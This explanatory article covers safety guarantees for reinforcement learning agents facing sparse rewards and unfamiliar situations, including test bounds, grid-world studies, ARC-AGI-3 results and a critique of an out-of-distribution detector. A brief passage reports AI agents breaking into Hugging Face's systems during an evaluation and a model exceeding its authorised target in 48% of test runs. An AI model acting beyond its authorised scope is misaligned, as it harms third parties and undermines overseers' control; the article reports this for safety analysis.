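# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents in open worlds with sparse rewards

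## What a safety guarantee says, and what rare rewards and open worlds do to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have trained agents to play board games, run heating and cooling systems, and control robots. They test an agent before putting it to work, often in thousands of simulated situations. A safety guarantee is a proved statement that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit in every environment that meets stated assumptions, which makes it stronger than a good test record. Such guarantees are hard to get for any learned behaviour, harder when the agent learned from rewards that almost never arrived, and harder still when it works in surroundings that nobody could fully describe beforehand.

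### A robot, a door and some pits

A wheeled robot, for example, starts in the lobby of a building with several open pits in its floors. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a particular door at the far end of the building, and 0 at every other moment. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the door, falls into a pit or runs out of time.

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. Here a state is the robot's position and heading, and the actions are to drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The transition probabilities might be such that driving forward on a dry floor moves the robot one metre in 99 cases out of 100 and makes it skid in the other. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state. Training adjusts the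 policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away usually multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1.

The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists the assumptions of this model. The agent observes the complete state, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and neither the transition probabilities nor the reward changes over time. Waxing a floor in a real building violates the last assumption because it changes the transition probabilities.

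The robot's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere and typically comes only when the robot completes the whole task. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) calls an environment sparse when a policy that picks every action with equal probability has almost no chance of reaching a reward. If only one sequence of twenty moves leads to the door, and the robot has four actions at each move, that chance is one in 4^20, or about one in a trillion. Until the first success, every policy appears to earn zero return, so the training algorithm has no signal for improving the policy and the robot keeps moving at random. DQN, an algorithm that learned many Atari video games well, never scored above zero in the sparse-reward game Montezuma's Revenge. Some later algorithms did much better by giving the agent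 a bonus for unfamiliar situations, but in this building the same bonus would also reward the robot for visiting a pit it had not seen before.

Sparse rewards force an agent to explore blindly for a long time, and if it trains in the real building, its falls during that time are real. Research on safe exploration addresses this problem. Sparse rewards also carry no information about hazards, since an episode that ends in a pit and one spent circling the lobby both score 0. They also fit many goals. If the door in training is green and stands at the end of a corridor, then "reach this door", "reach the end of the corridor" and "reach something green" all earn the same reward. The agent may therefore learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently in a new building, which is called goal misgeneralization.

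Once the robot has found the door, a fall does lower its return, because it loses the reward it would have gone on to collect. But that loss can be too small to make the safer route optimal. Suppose a 30-step route runs along the edge of a pit, with a 5% chance of a fall, and a 50-step route avoids the pit. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth about 0.95 × 0.99^30 = 0.70 and the long one 0.99^50 = 0.61. The optimal policy for this reward takes the short route and falls in one episode out of twenty, so better training would not prevent the falls.

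### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for the robot might be that, with 95% confidence, the robot falls into a pit in at most 0.3% of episodes in this building, provided that the episodes in use resemble those in the test. This guarantee has five parts, each of which can fail separately: a harm property (falling into a pit), a probability (at most 0.3%), a confidence level (95%), a range of environments (this building) and an assumption (resemblance).

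Someone has to specify the harm property, because a sparse reward function will not. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, gives each world a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that scores the agent on what the designers actually want. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing agents whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, leaves the definition to the buyer. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting missed goals as failures prevents an agent from passing the test by staying still to avoid harm.

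Their results show how much depends on the definition. In a simulated navigation task, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, reached the goal in all 10,000 test episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6% of them. Another agent was trained with a penalty on safety cost and tested under small bounded disturbances. The average upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3% with a budget of 100, and 47.5% when the same agent was held to a budget of 25. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for keeping agents within a safety budget while they adapt to new tasks. This method also needs a cost signal and a budget supplied from outside, and the paper's authors warn that hazards missing from the model remain a risk.

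The probability in a guarantee is the share of episodes in which the robot falls, while the confidence is the share of occasions on which the test procedure, run on fresh random data, would yield a true bound. A guarantee with both numbers is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) gives the standard definition for learning algorithms: with probability at least 1 − δ over the random examples, the algorithm returns a rule whose error is at most ε. Someone who tries nine policies and reports only the one with a clean record cannot claim 95% confidence, because each policy tested adds another chance of error. When GS and colleagues certify one agent under nine noise settings at once, they divide the permitted 10% chance of error by nine and hold each setting to that stricter level.

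The range of environments may be one building, all buildings of a certain type, or every building whose floor friction lies between two limits (an uncertainty set, in robust control). The assumptions connect the evidence to that range. For a statistical test, they include independent episodes and a policy that stays fixed after the test. GS and colleagues make the episodes independent by resetting the simulator to a new random state each time. If a robot keeps learning at work, its policy is no longer the one that was tested.

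Empirical robustness is a more modest claim than a guarantee. It means only that an agent performed well when tested on a chosen set of altered environments. A random sample of test episodes can support a proved bound for the source it came from, but a hand-picked list of variations cannot, however long it is. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their own test worlds can reveal a problem but never prove that none exists. One of those worlds has a bridge across a lake of lava. They trained two agents for a million steps on one layout, then moved the bridge up or down by a single cell. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, minus one per step, but the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5. Sometimes they ran straight at the lava, and sometimes they bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

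Agents trained with explicit safety constraints have shown a similar gap. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe-learning algorithms in a diabetes care simulator. Policies that satisfied the constraints during training frequently violated safety requirements on new patients.

### Five kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. There are several kinds, which damage a guarantee in different ways.

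Sometimes only the observations change, as when someone remounts the robot's camera or the lens gets dirty. GS and colleagues added random noise to the sensor readings of the PPO agent that had never missed its goal. With noise set to 5% of each sensor's range, it missed in 4.8% of episodes, and at 10% it missed in 31%. The agent trained with a safety penalty had passed their test without noise, failing in 2.9% of episodes, but at the 5% setting it failed in 39%. These results are from simulations, but the same thing happens with hardware. *SEVI* (2026), a study of safe learning on physical robots, altered camera viewpoints, object layouts and cables in its evaluation but kept the task and the definition of harm the same. On a scale that measures distance relative to the spread of the training data, the altered scenes in a USB task were more than 8.5 units from that data, compared with about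 1.2 for ordinary scenes.

When the dynamics shift, a robot still sees correctly but its actions have different effects, as on a freshly waxed floor. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) treats friction, mass and gravity as hidden quantities, proposes a filter for risky actions, and proves probabilistic bounds for it. The paper names false confidence as the method's main danger, because users may trust the bounds where its modelling assumptions don't hold. Delay also counts as a change in dynamics. In a simulated driving task, GS and colleagues found that an agent tolerated some random variation in the physics but was unreliable when its commands took effect late.

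A shift in frequency changes only how often familiar situations occur. In testing, the robot mostly started from the lobby, but in use it mostly starts from a storeroom beside the pits. A density-ratio bound limits this kind of shift by requiring that no situation be more than some number C times as likely in use as in training. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of a health model that is trained on people affiliated with universities, who are younger and better cared for than average, and then used for everyone.

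The goal can change while the building stays the same. If management wants deliveries at a different door, the robot still navigates well but goes to the old one. In commercial use, this mismatch may exist from the first day, because the vendor trained the robot for one reward and the client needs another.

The last kind is support shift, in which situations occur that had probability zero in training. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), a robot that can move and switch on a light encounters a door that is missing from its planning model. In the building with pits, the new object might be a sheet of cardboard that a worker has laid across a hole. Settings where this can happen are called open worlds, and they can contain objects, actions or dynamics absent from both training and the designers' model.

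Whether a change counts as new depends on what the training covered. The lava bridge moved by only one cell, but the agents had trained on a single map, so every other map had probability zero in training. Leike and colleagues point out that the test would have been much easier if the agents had trained on many positions of the bridge. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same observation about its grid worlds, in one of which a gate that was open throughout training stays closed for the first few moments of the test. The common label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both what the training distribution would rarely produce and what it would never produce, although the two are very different for a guarantee.

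It can also be hard to tell which shift has occurred. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a robot policy that researchers re-tested after reorganising their laboratory. Although they took care to restore the same starting conditions, the policy failed in all eight runs. Presumably, something outside their list of conditions had changed.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

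Suppose the robot completes 1,000 independent episodes without a fall. If its true fall rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00299. A robot with a higher fall rate would do this less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because the bound is close to 3/n for n episodes without a failure. GS and colleagues use the same formula for zero failures and calculate that 45 episodes are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. A single failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes.

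A robot whose true fall rate equals the 0.3% bound has a 95% chance of falling at least once in its next thousand trips. A thousand trips without a fall are therefore weak evidence of safety if a fall would destroy the robot or injure someone.

If the mix of situations changes with a density-ratio bound of 10, no situation is more than ten times as frequent in use as in testing. The fall rate in use is the sum, over all situations, of each situation's frequency in use times the chance of a fall there. Each term is at most ten times what it was in testing, so the sum is too, and the bound becomes 3%. Pagnoni and colleagues prove this step in general form for the error of a learned rule. The rate can actually rise tenfold if all the falls happen in the storeroom and the robot now starts there ten times as often.

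The ratio has to hold for whole episodes, and small differences at each step can compound. Suppose that at each step some outcome is up to 1.1 times as likely in use as it was in testing. Over 50 steps the ratio can reach 1.1^50, or about 117, and the 0.3% becomes 35%. Testers can't learn C from the clean runs, so they need data from the place of use or an argument about it. In *Compositionality in Time Series*, Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025) infer how close two sources of data are by comparing a model's error on each. That method doesn't work for a fall that has never happened, because there is no error to compare. When the evidence is too weak, a tester can decline to certify. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study question-answering systems under a density-ratio bound. Their procedure returns a refusal when it cannot certify both a ceiling on wrong answers and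 a minimum share of questions answered.

Finally, suppose 1% of the episodes in deployment are of a kind that the test never sampled, such as those with cardboard over a pit. The tester knows nothing about the fall rate in these episodes and has to allow for 100%. The other 99% keep their bound of 3%, so the overall bound is 0.99 × 3% + 1%, or about 4%. More testing of the old kind can lower only the 3% bound.

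| Clean test episodes | Use matches the test | Density-ratio bound of 10 | The same, plus 1% of episodes of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 1.03% |

The last column stops at 1% because the tests can't reveal what happens in situations they didn't sample, not because of the formula. Suppose two buildings match in everything the tests sampled, but cardboard on the floor covers solid concrete in one and a pit in the other. If the test episodes contained no cardboard, they come out the same in both buildings, and no analysis of them can tell which building is dangerous. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also reaches this limit. Where the new distribution puts weight on cases outside the old one, the old data don't determine the correct answers, so the error can't be estimated.

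To bring the total below 1%, the designer has to sample the new episodes, confine the robot to conditions that the test covered, or assume something about how the robot behaves around unfamiliar objects. In the last case, the guarantee is only as good as the assumption. The 1% is also an assumption. A long log from the building might support it, but a designer who has never thought of cardboard over a pit has no estimate of how often it occurs.

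## Grid-world agents that meet objects they were not trained on

Researchers train an agent in a simple simulated world, add an object or change a rule, and measure how the agent copes. Most of these experiments use grid worlds, which are maps of square cells. Grid worlds run fast on ordinary computers, and the researcher can alter one thing at a time.

*Advancing towards Safe Reinforcement Learning over Sparse Environments with Out-of-Distribution Observations* (Martinez-Seras, Andres and Del Ser, 2024) compares ways for agents with sparse rewards to detect an unfamiliar object in their observations and then adapt their knowledge. A program generated the test worlds, so an agent could not succeed by memorising one map. According to the abstract, transferring knowledge after a detection depends crucially on how sparse the rewards are and how the new object changes the state transitions the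 agent has learned. The abstract presents the results as groundwork for later research on safety guarantees. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) has since proposed a common framework for testing such detectors.

### How one object breaks a learned routine

Both factors also appear in *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which uses a more elaborate grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft. Agents must make a pogo stick, a task with 13 steps, including breaking a block of platinum, collecting rubber from an oak log and trading with a trader. After four million time steps of training, the agents succeeded in every episode.

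The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In one version, the agent could break a tree only with an axe, a tool it had never used. In another, fences surrounded the oak logs. In a third, the crafting table was on fire, and the agent first had to fetch a bucket of water.

Before the first change, the action "break" in front of a tree always produced a log, but afterwards it did nothing without the axe. An agent that always picks the action it ranks highest in a given state will then keep trying to break the tree until time runs out. Nearly everything else it has learned is still correct, including how to walk, turn and trade, but each step depends on the one before, so one wrong transition ruins the whole task. Agents that simply carried over their trained networks fell from 100% success to 0% in the axe, fence and fire versions, and to about 5% in a fourth version, where the agent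 had to stand one cell further from the trader.

The cardboard over the pit causes the same kind of error. The robot has learned that driving forward moves it one metre, but here driving forward makes it fall. The agent loses some time on the tree that won't break and has a chance to learn from it, whereas the robot may not get a second attempt.

A person might avoid the cardboard without having seen that hazard before. *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* points out that people go round an immovable obstacle whether it is a wall, a hole in the ground or someone's car. An agent that learned to recognise pits by their dark outline has no general category of immovable obstacles.

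### Which knowledge survives when rewards are rare

An agent that keeps learning after a new object appears can reuse its policy, its estimates of future reward, and its knowledge of what its actions do, but the object affects some of these more than others. A fence around a log doesn't change what happens when the agent turns left, so most of its knowledge about actions remains usable. The estimates of future reward are affected more. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.9 whenever it stands in front of a tree. If it can no longer break the tree, that estimate is wrong, and so are the estimates for all the earlier states that used to lead there.

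With a sparse reward, the agent can correct these estimates only from the fact that the episode ended with zero, which is the same whether the first step failed or the twelfth. A learning algorithm that makes actions less likely after an episode with a lower reward than expected can therefore weaken correct habits along with the wrong one, before the agent has found the new solution. A dense reward, given for each completed step, would at least confirm that breaking the platinum was still right. Goel and colleagues trained their agents with a dense reward before the change because the task was so hard to learn, so their results describe agents that had more help than a sparse reward gives.

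Even so, these agents needed between 114,000 and 854,000 more time steps to recover from the harmful changes. The researchers also tested hybrid agents, which follow a symbolic plan and use reinforcement learning only when an action in the plan fails. A failed action shows where the hybrid's knowledge is wrong, without any reward. The hybrids recovered in 66,000 to 264,000 steps. According to the paper, they recovered faster from every change, but in its own results for the burning table, the ordinary transferred agent took 127,000 steps on average, about half as many as either hybrid.

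Giving the transferred agents a bonus for surprising outcomes cut the average recovery time with the trader from 351,000 steps to 227,000, but raised it with the fence from 702,000 to 854,000. Individual runs varied widely. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot can rarely practise for that long.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* reports a wider comparison of eleven exploration methods on five environmental changes. Methods that sought diverse experience or added randomness generally adapted best, but the methods differed much less when the change made the task harder. This matters for safety because a new hazard usually makes a task harder. Adding randomness also makes the agent take random steps near whatever has changed, which may be the hazard itself.

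### Measuring recovery

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool that changes a grid world at a time the agent does not know in advance. The paper classifies changes by whether they affect an object or how an action works, whether they concern a property of one thing or a relation between several, and whether they make the best solution longer (a barrier), shorter (a shortcut) or different but equally long (a delta). The tool comes with eleven example changes, such as making a door need two keys instead of one.

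Their demonstration used a six-by-six grid with one door and two keys. They trained an agent with PPO for 500,000 steps, then switched which key opened the door. They report four measures:

| Measure in NovGrid | What it measures | Result for the PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Performance right after the change, above that of a random agent | 0.0531 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Performance after one further episode of learning | 0.22 |
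| Adaptive efficiency | Steps needed to reach stable performance again | About 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Final performance after the change, above that of a random agent | 0.8 |

The random agent scored zero, so the trained agent was hardly better than chance immediately after the switch. It took 300,000 steps to learn that the other key now opens the door, or roughly 1,200 episodes at the average length during training. Comparing "resilience" across papers requires care because the later dissertation redefines it as the drop from the agent's best earlier performance, which makes a high value bad instead of good.

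In these worlds, touching lava ends the episode with no reward. One of NovGrid's eleven examples makes lava harmless. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) added the reverse case, in which lava that was safe during training becomes lethal. This is the closest match to the cardboard case, because a route the agent learned to trust now leads through a hazard. NovGrid's four measures cover performance and learning time, but not how often the agent touches lethal lava while learning.

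The results also assume that the number of actions, the format of the observations and the goal stay the same, and that the change happens all at once. The dissertation acknowledges that its approach doesn't provide a numerical distance between the old world and the new one. Without one, good results on the eleven tested changes don't put a limit on the effect of an untested change.

### Rare objects and unseen objects

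In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) controlled how rare unfamiliar objects were in Crafter, a simplified survival game in the style of Minecraft. Each episode has a new map, and the agent can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe or defeating a zombie. The researchers created 15 altered versions of the game, called CrafterOOD. Some change how objects look, and the others change how many objects there are.

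In the first group, trees, cows, zombies and other common objects each had four looks. In the test, the agents met only the last three looks, each a third of the time. The frequency of each of those three looks in training was varied from 25% down to zero.

This makes it possible to calculate the density ratio for a single object's appearance. If an appearance made up 1% of training and 33.3% of the test, it is about 33 times as likely in the test. The table compares an agent with memory to an object-centred agent, whose network divides the image into patches and learns which ones to attend to. Agents score higher for unlocking more achievements, and difficult achievements count for more.

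| Share of each test look in training | Density ratio | Agent with memory: training → test | Object-centred agent: training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 | 9.7 → 9.7 |
| 16% | 2.1 | 11.5 → 11.4 | 9.6 → 10.6 |
| 8% | 4.2 | 10.7 → 10.4 | 9.8 → 9.2 |
| 4% | 8.3 | 11.5 → 10.1 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
| 2% | 17 | 11.4 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.9 |
| 1% | 33 | 11.9 → 8.2 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| 0% | No bound exists | 10.7 → 5.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

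Both agents scored well until the object appearances used in testing became quite rare in training. Even 1% exposure to them gave considerably better scores than none. In the last row, which is a support shift because those appearances were absent from training, the scores fell further but did not collapse. Stanić and colleagues explain that the agents then relied on chance or on objects that had kept their usual appearance, such as water and iron.

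An average score can therefore hold up fairly well under a support shift, even though a bound based on density ratios no longer exists. This is somewhat reassuring about performance, but much less so about safety. Zombies were among the objects whose appearance changed, and the score doesn't show whether an agent collected less wood or died early because it didn't recognise one.

Changing the number of objects lowered scores more. In the most extreme test, agents moved from a world with about 764 trees and 3 zombies to one with 52 trees and 60 zombies. A standard PPO agent's score fell from 14.6 to 3.0, and the object-centred agent's fell from 17.8 to 4.9. The agents probably died more often in the harder world, but the published scores don't measure death rates.

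Crafter at least includes harm in its reward. An agent loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 1 for each new achievement. An agent trained on this reward will accept losing up to ten health points for one new achievement, if the injury doesn't reduce its later rewards. The game's designers chose that trade-off, and a buyer of a real robot might want a very different one.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

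The best systems now adapt much faster, and they do so without retraining in each game. They are large language models, which carry what they learn from one move to the next as text. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test that they lead, which consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, which part of the screen it controls and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition. Each uses a 64 by 64 grid, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

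ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists finding the goal "with only sparse rewards" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The score counts completed levels and gives no credit for partly finished ones.

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions it uses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation divides the human's action count by the model's and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 receives 25%. The Foundation also planned to stop models at five times the human action count, so a model could not take the hundreds of thousands of steps that the NovGrid agent needed.

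In March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best frontier model in the launch results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the Standard harness, software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes as it plays.

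Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Sol's result also depends heavily on the set-up. OpenAI puts it at 38.3% when the model retains its reasoning and summarises old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A safety guarantee for such an agent would have to cover the harness as well as the model, because changing only the software around the model can change its behaviour this much.

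The rise from 0.37% to 62.7% is strong evidence that models have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. How far this ability extends beyond this style of game is less clear. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the Foundation had published the format, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder describes a private test called Witness, in which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Hand-written harnesses can transfer even worse. In a test at the time of the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a custom harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

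Results on public and hidden games should also be interpreted separately. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes competition results, where systems play hidden games on a single graphics processor without internet access, from results that developers report themselves on the public games. No independent party has certified the developers' scores, and developers can study the public games in advance.

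### What an exploratory move costs

Trying an unknown action is usually sensible in ARC-AGI-3. If a person finishes a level in 20 moves and a model takes 25 because it used five to find out what the actions do, the model still receives 64% for that level. The score is the same whether those five moves did nothing or would have broken something in a real building. A robot beside the covered pit needs to know which actions are safe before it tries them, and the efficiency score doesn't measure that.

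An average score over games also does not bound an agent's failure rate. Even a perfect score on the 55 semi-private games would not give a failure rate for delivery routes or hospital wards, because the Foundation did not sample the games from those places. It built them to be unfamiliar, free of outside knowledge and solvable by people. If they were a random sample of the situations in which someone planned to use an agent, completing all 55 would put its failure rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure calculation.

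Measuring harm requires a separate test with its own definition of harm. OpenAI describes one such test on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. It based the test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time.

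## A detector that promises to notice unfamiliar situations

An agent does not have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar situation if it can recognise the situation and stop. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a separate program that monitors the agent and raises an alarm when events no longer resemble training. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims to guarantee that its detector catches unfamiliar situations with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. With δ = 0.05, the detector would catch 95% of them.

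### How the detector works

The detector checks transitions, which are steps from one state to the next. Prashant and colleagues call a transition out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. They also want the detector to raise an alarm when the agent reaches a state it rarely visited in training, or one where the outcome is mostly random whatever the agent does.

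The main component is a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from them. Here the input is the next state, and the network also receives the current state. It doesn't need the action, because the trained policy determines that from the current state. After training on ordinary driving, the network should be good at rebuilding a state one metre further down the corridor and bad at rebuilding one at the bottom of a pit. The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt state is from the real one.

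The method has four steps:

1. The agent runs in the training environment with its finished policy, and five autoencoders with different random starting weights learn from its transitions.
2. The agent runs for some more steps in the same environment. Each autoencoder produces one error per step, and the algorithm sorts all the errors from smallest to largest.
3. The algorithm takes the error at position δ in this list as its threshold. With 2,000 steps there are 10,000 errors, so for δ = 0.05 the threshold is the 500th smallest.
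4. In use, all five autoencoders rebuild each new transition. The alarm sounds only if all five errors reach the threshold.

### What the calibration guarantees

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses past scores to set a limit that a new score from the same source has a known probability of exceeding. Suppose a tester has 999 errors from familiar transitions and draws one more from the same source. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being one of the 50 largest. If the alarm sounds only for errors that large, it will sound on 5% of familiar transitions, even if the autoencoder is poor.

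The argument does not cover unfamiliar transitions, because the calibration data contain none. To guarantee a limit on missed detections, the tester has to assume that errors on unfamiliar transitions fall below the threshold no more often than errors on familiar ones. Under that assumption, a threshold with only 5% of the errors on familiar transitions below it would miss at most 5% of unfamiliar transitions.

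The published algorithm sets its threshold so low that about 95% of errors on familiar transitions lie above it. With one autoencoder, the alarm would therefore sound on about 95% of those transitions. A program that raised the alarm at random on 95% of steps would have the same detection rate.

The algorithm's threshold position of 0.05 may be a mistake. The paper introduces conformal prediction with a score that is high for familiar data, so unusual cases are at the bottom of the list. The algorithm instead uses reconstruction error, which is low for familiar data, so unusual cases are at the top and the matching threshold would be at position 0.95. The algorithm reverses the comparison but doesn't move the threshold. However, Prashant and colleagues also write that guaranteeing a high detection rate makes the false-positive rate high, which fits the algorithm as printed. Moving the threshold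 to 0.95 would cut false alarms to about 5%, but 1 − δ would then no longer describe the detection rate.

The detector uses five autoencoders to reduce false alarms, and requiring all five to agree helps a little. On average, each autoencoder's error has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold on a familiar transition. The chance that at least one does is at most 25%, so the alarm still sounds on at least 75% of familiar transitions. If the five errors were independent, it would sound on 0.95^5, or about 77%, of them.

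The same rule makes misses more likely, because one low error prevents the alarm. If each autoencoder has up to a 5% chance of a low error on an unfamiliar transition, the detector can miss up to 25% of unfamiliar transitions. Setting δ to 0.01 would lower that limit to 5%, but then the alarm would sound on at least 95% of familiar transitions.

The assumption about unfamiliar transitions is also doubtful. In OOD-RL-Bench, their test framework for detectors, Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well. If the robot catches its wheels on a cable, for example, its next state is the same as its current one. The autoencoder already receives the current state, so it may rebuild the next one almost perfectly.

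### What the experiments measured

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking with a four-legged robot, controlling a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had 2,000 test episodes. The researchers left 1,000 unchanged, randomly disturbed the agent's actions in 500, and randomized physical quantities such as gravity or mass in the other 500.

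They report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Of the four competing detectors, PEDM measures how badly a group of models predicts the next state, DEXTER looks for unusual patterns over several steps, and MC-DC and UBOOD estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a neural network.

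| Task | New detector, overall | Best rival, overall | New detector, changed environments | Best rival, changed environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (spacecraft) | 0.807 | 0.761 (UBOOD) | 0.762 | 0.657 (DEXTER) |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.875 | 0.799 (PEDM) | 0.814 | 0.799 (PEDM) |
| Pendulum | 0.765 | 0.753 (UBOOD) | 0.733 | 0.706 (PEDM) |
| CartPole (pole on a cart) | 0.759 | 0.725 (UBOOD) | 0.747 | 0.706 (DEXTER) |

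The new detector had the highest overall AUC in every task, from 0.76 to 0.88. But its overall figure includes tests on rarely visited states, which those for PEDM and DEXTER leave out. The last two columns compare the three more fairly, and there the new detector's lead in the Ant task is only 0.015. DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in three of the four tasks.

These results don't test the guarantee, because AUC does not depend on δ. They do suggest that a 95% detection rate would bring many false alarms. If familiar and unfamiliar scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.81 that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases would also flag about 66% of familiar ones.

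### Why the steps of an episode are a problem

The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but successive steps of an episode usually don't. A robot that skids at step 40 is still off course at step 41, so large errors tend to cluster. The robot also starts in the lobby and reaches the corridor later, so shuffling its steps would produce an impossible journey.

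The 10,000 errors in the example come from only 2,000 steps, and those steps may come from ten or twenty episodes. If the robot didn't skid in any of those episodes, the list contains no information about skidding. The exact guarantee from the ranking argument no longer applies, though a long enough calibration run may still give a good estimate of how often errors cross the threshold on average.

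Mittag and colleagues show how much a detector's scores can change over an episode. They took fault-free LunarLander episodes and labelled the last two thirds of each one as abnormal. One detector separated the two parts with an AUC of 0.81, and five others reached AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68, only because their scores drifted during the flight. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each score after a real fault with the score at the same moment of a fault-free flight. The first detector's AUC on real faults then fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

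One solution is to calibrate on whole episodes. If each episode starts from a fresh random state and the policy stays fixed, the episodes are exchangeable even though their steps are not. The tester records the highest score in each of 99 familiar episodes and sets the threshold at the highest of those 99 scores. The next familiar episode then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. A per-episode guarantee is also more useful than a per-step one, because a false-alarm rate of 5% per step means an average of 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode.

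### Whether a better detector could remove the assumption

Whole-episode calibration still limits only false alarms. A limit on misses would have to hold for situations the detector has never encountered, and there are theorems about when that is possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that train only on familiar examples and must then sort familiar inputs into classes and recognise unfamiliar ones. They define detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule. The same limit on the remaining gap must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

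Detection is not learnable if the theory allows every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the two can overlap. This is again the problem of two buildings that look the same in the available data. If most of what looks like plain floor in one building is really a painted cover over a pit, only that building needs an alarm for plain floor. But identical training pictures produce the same detector for both.

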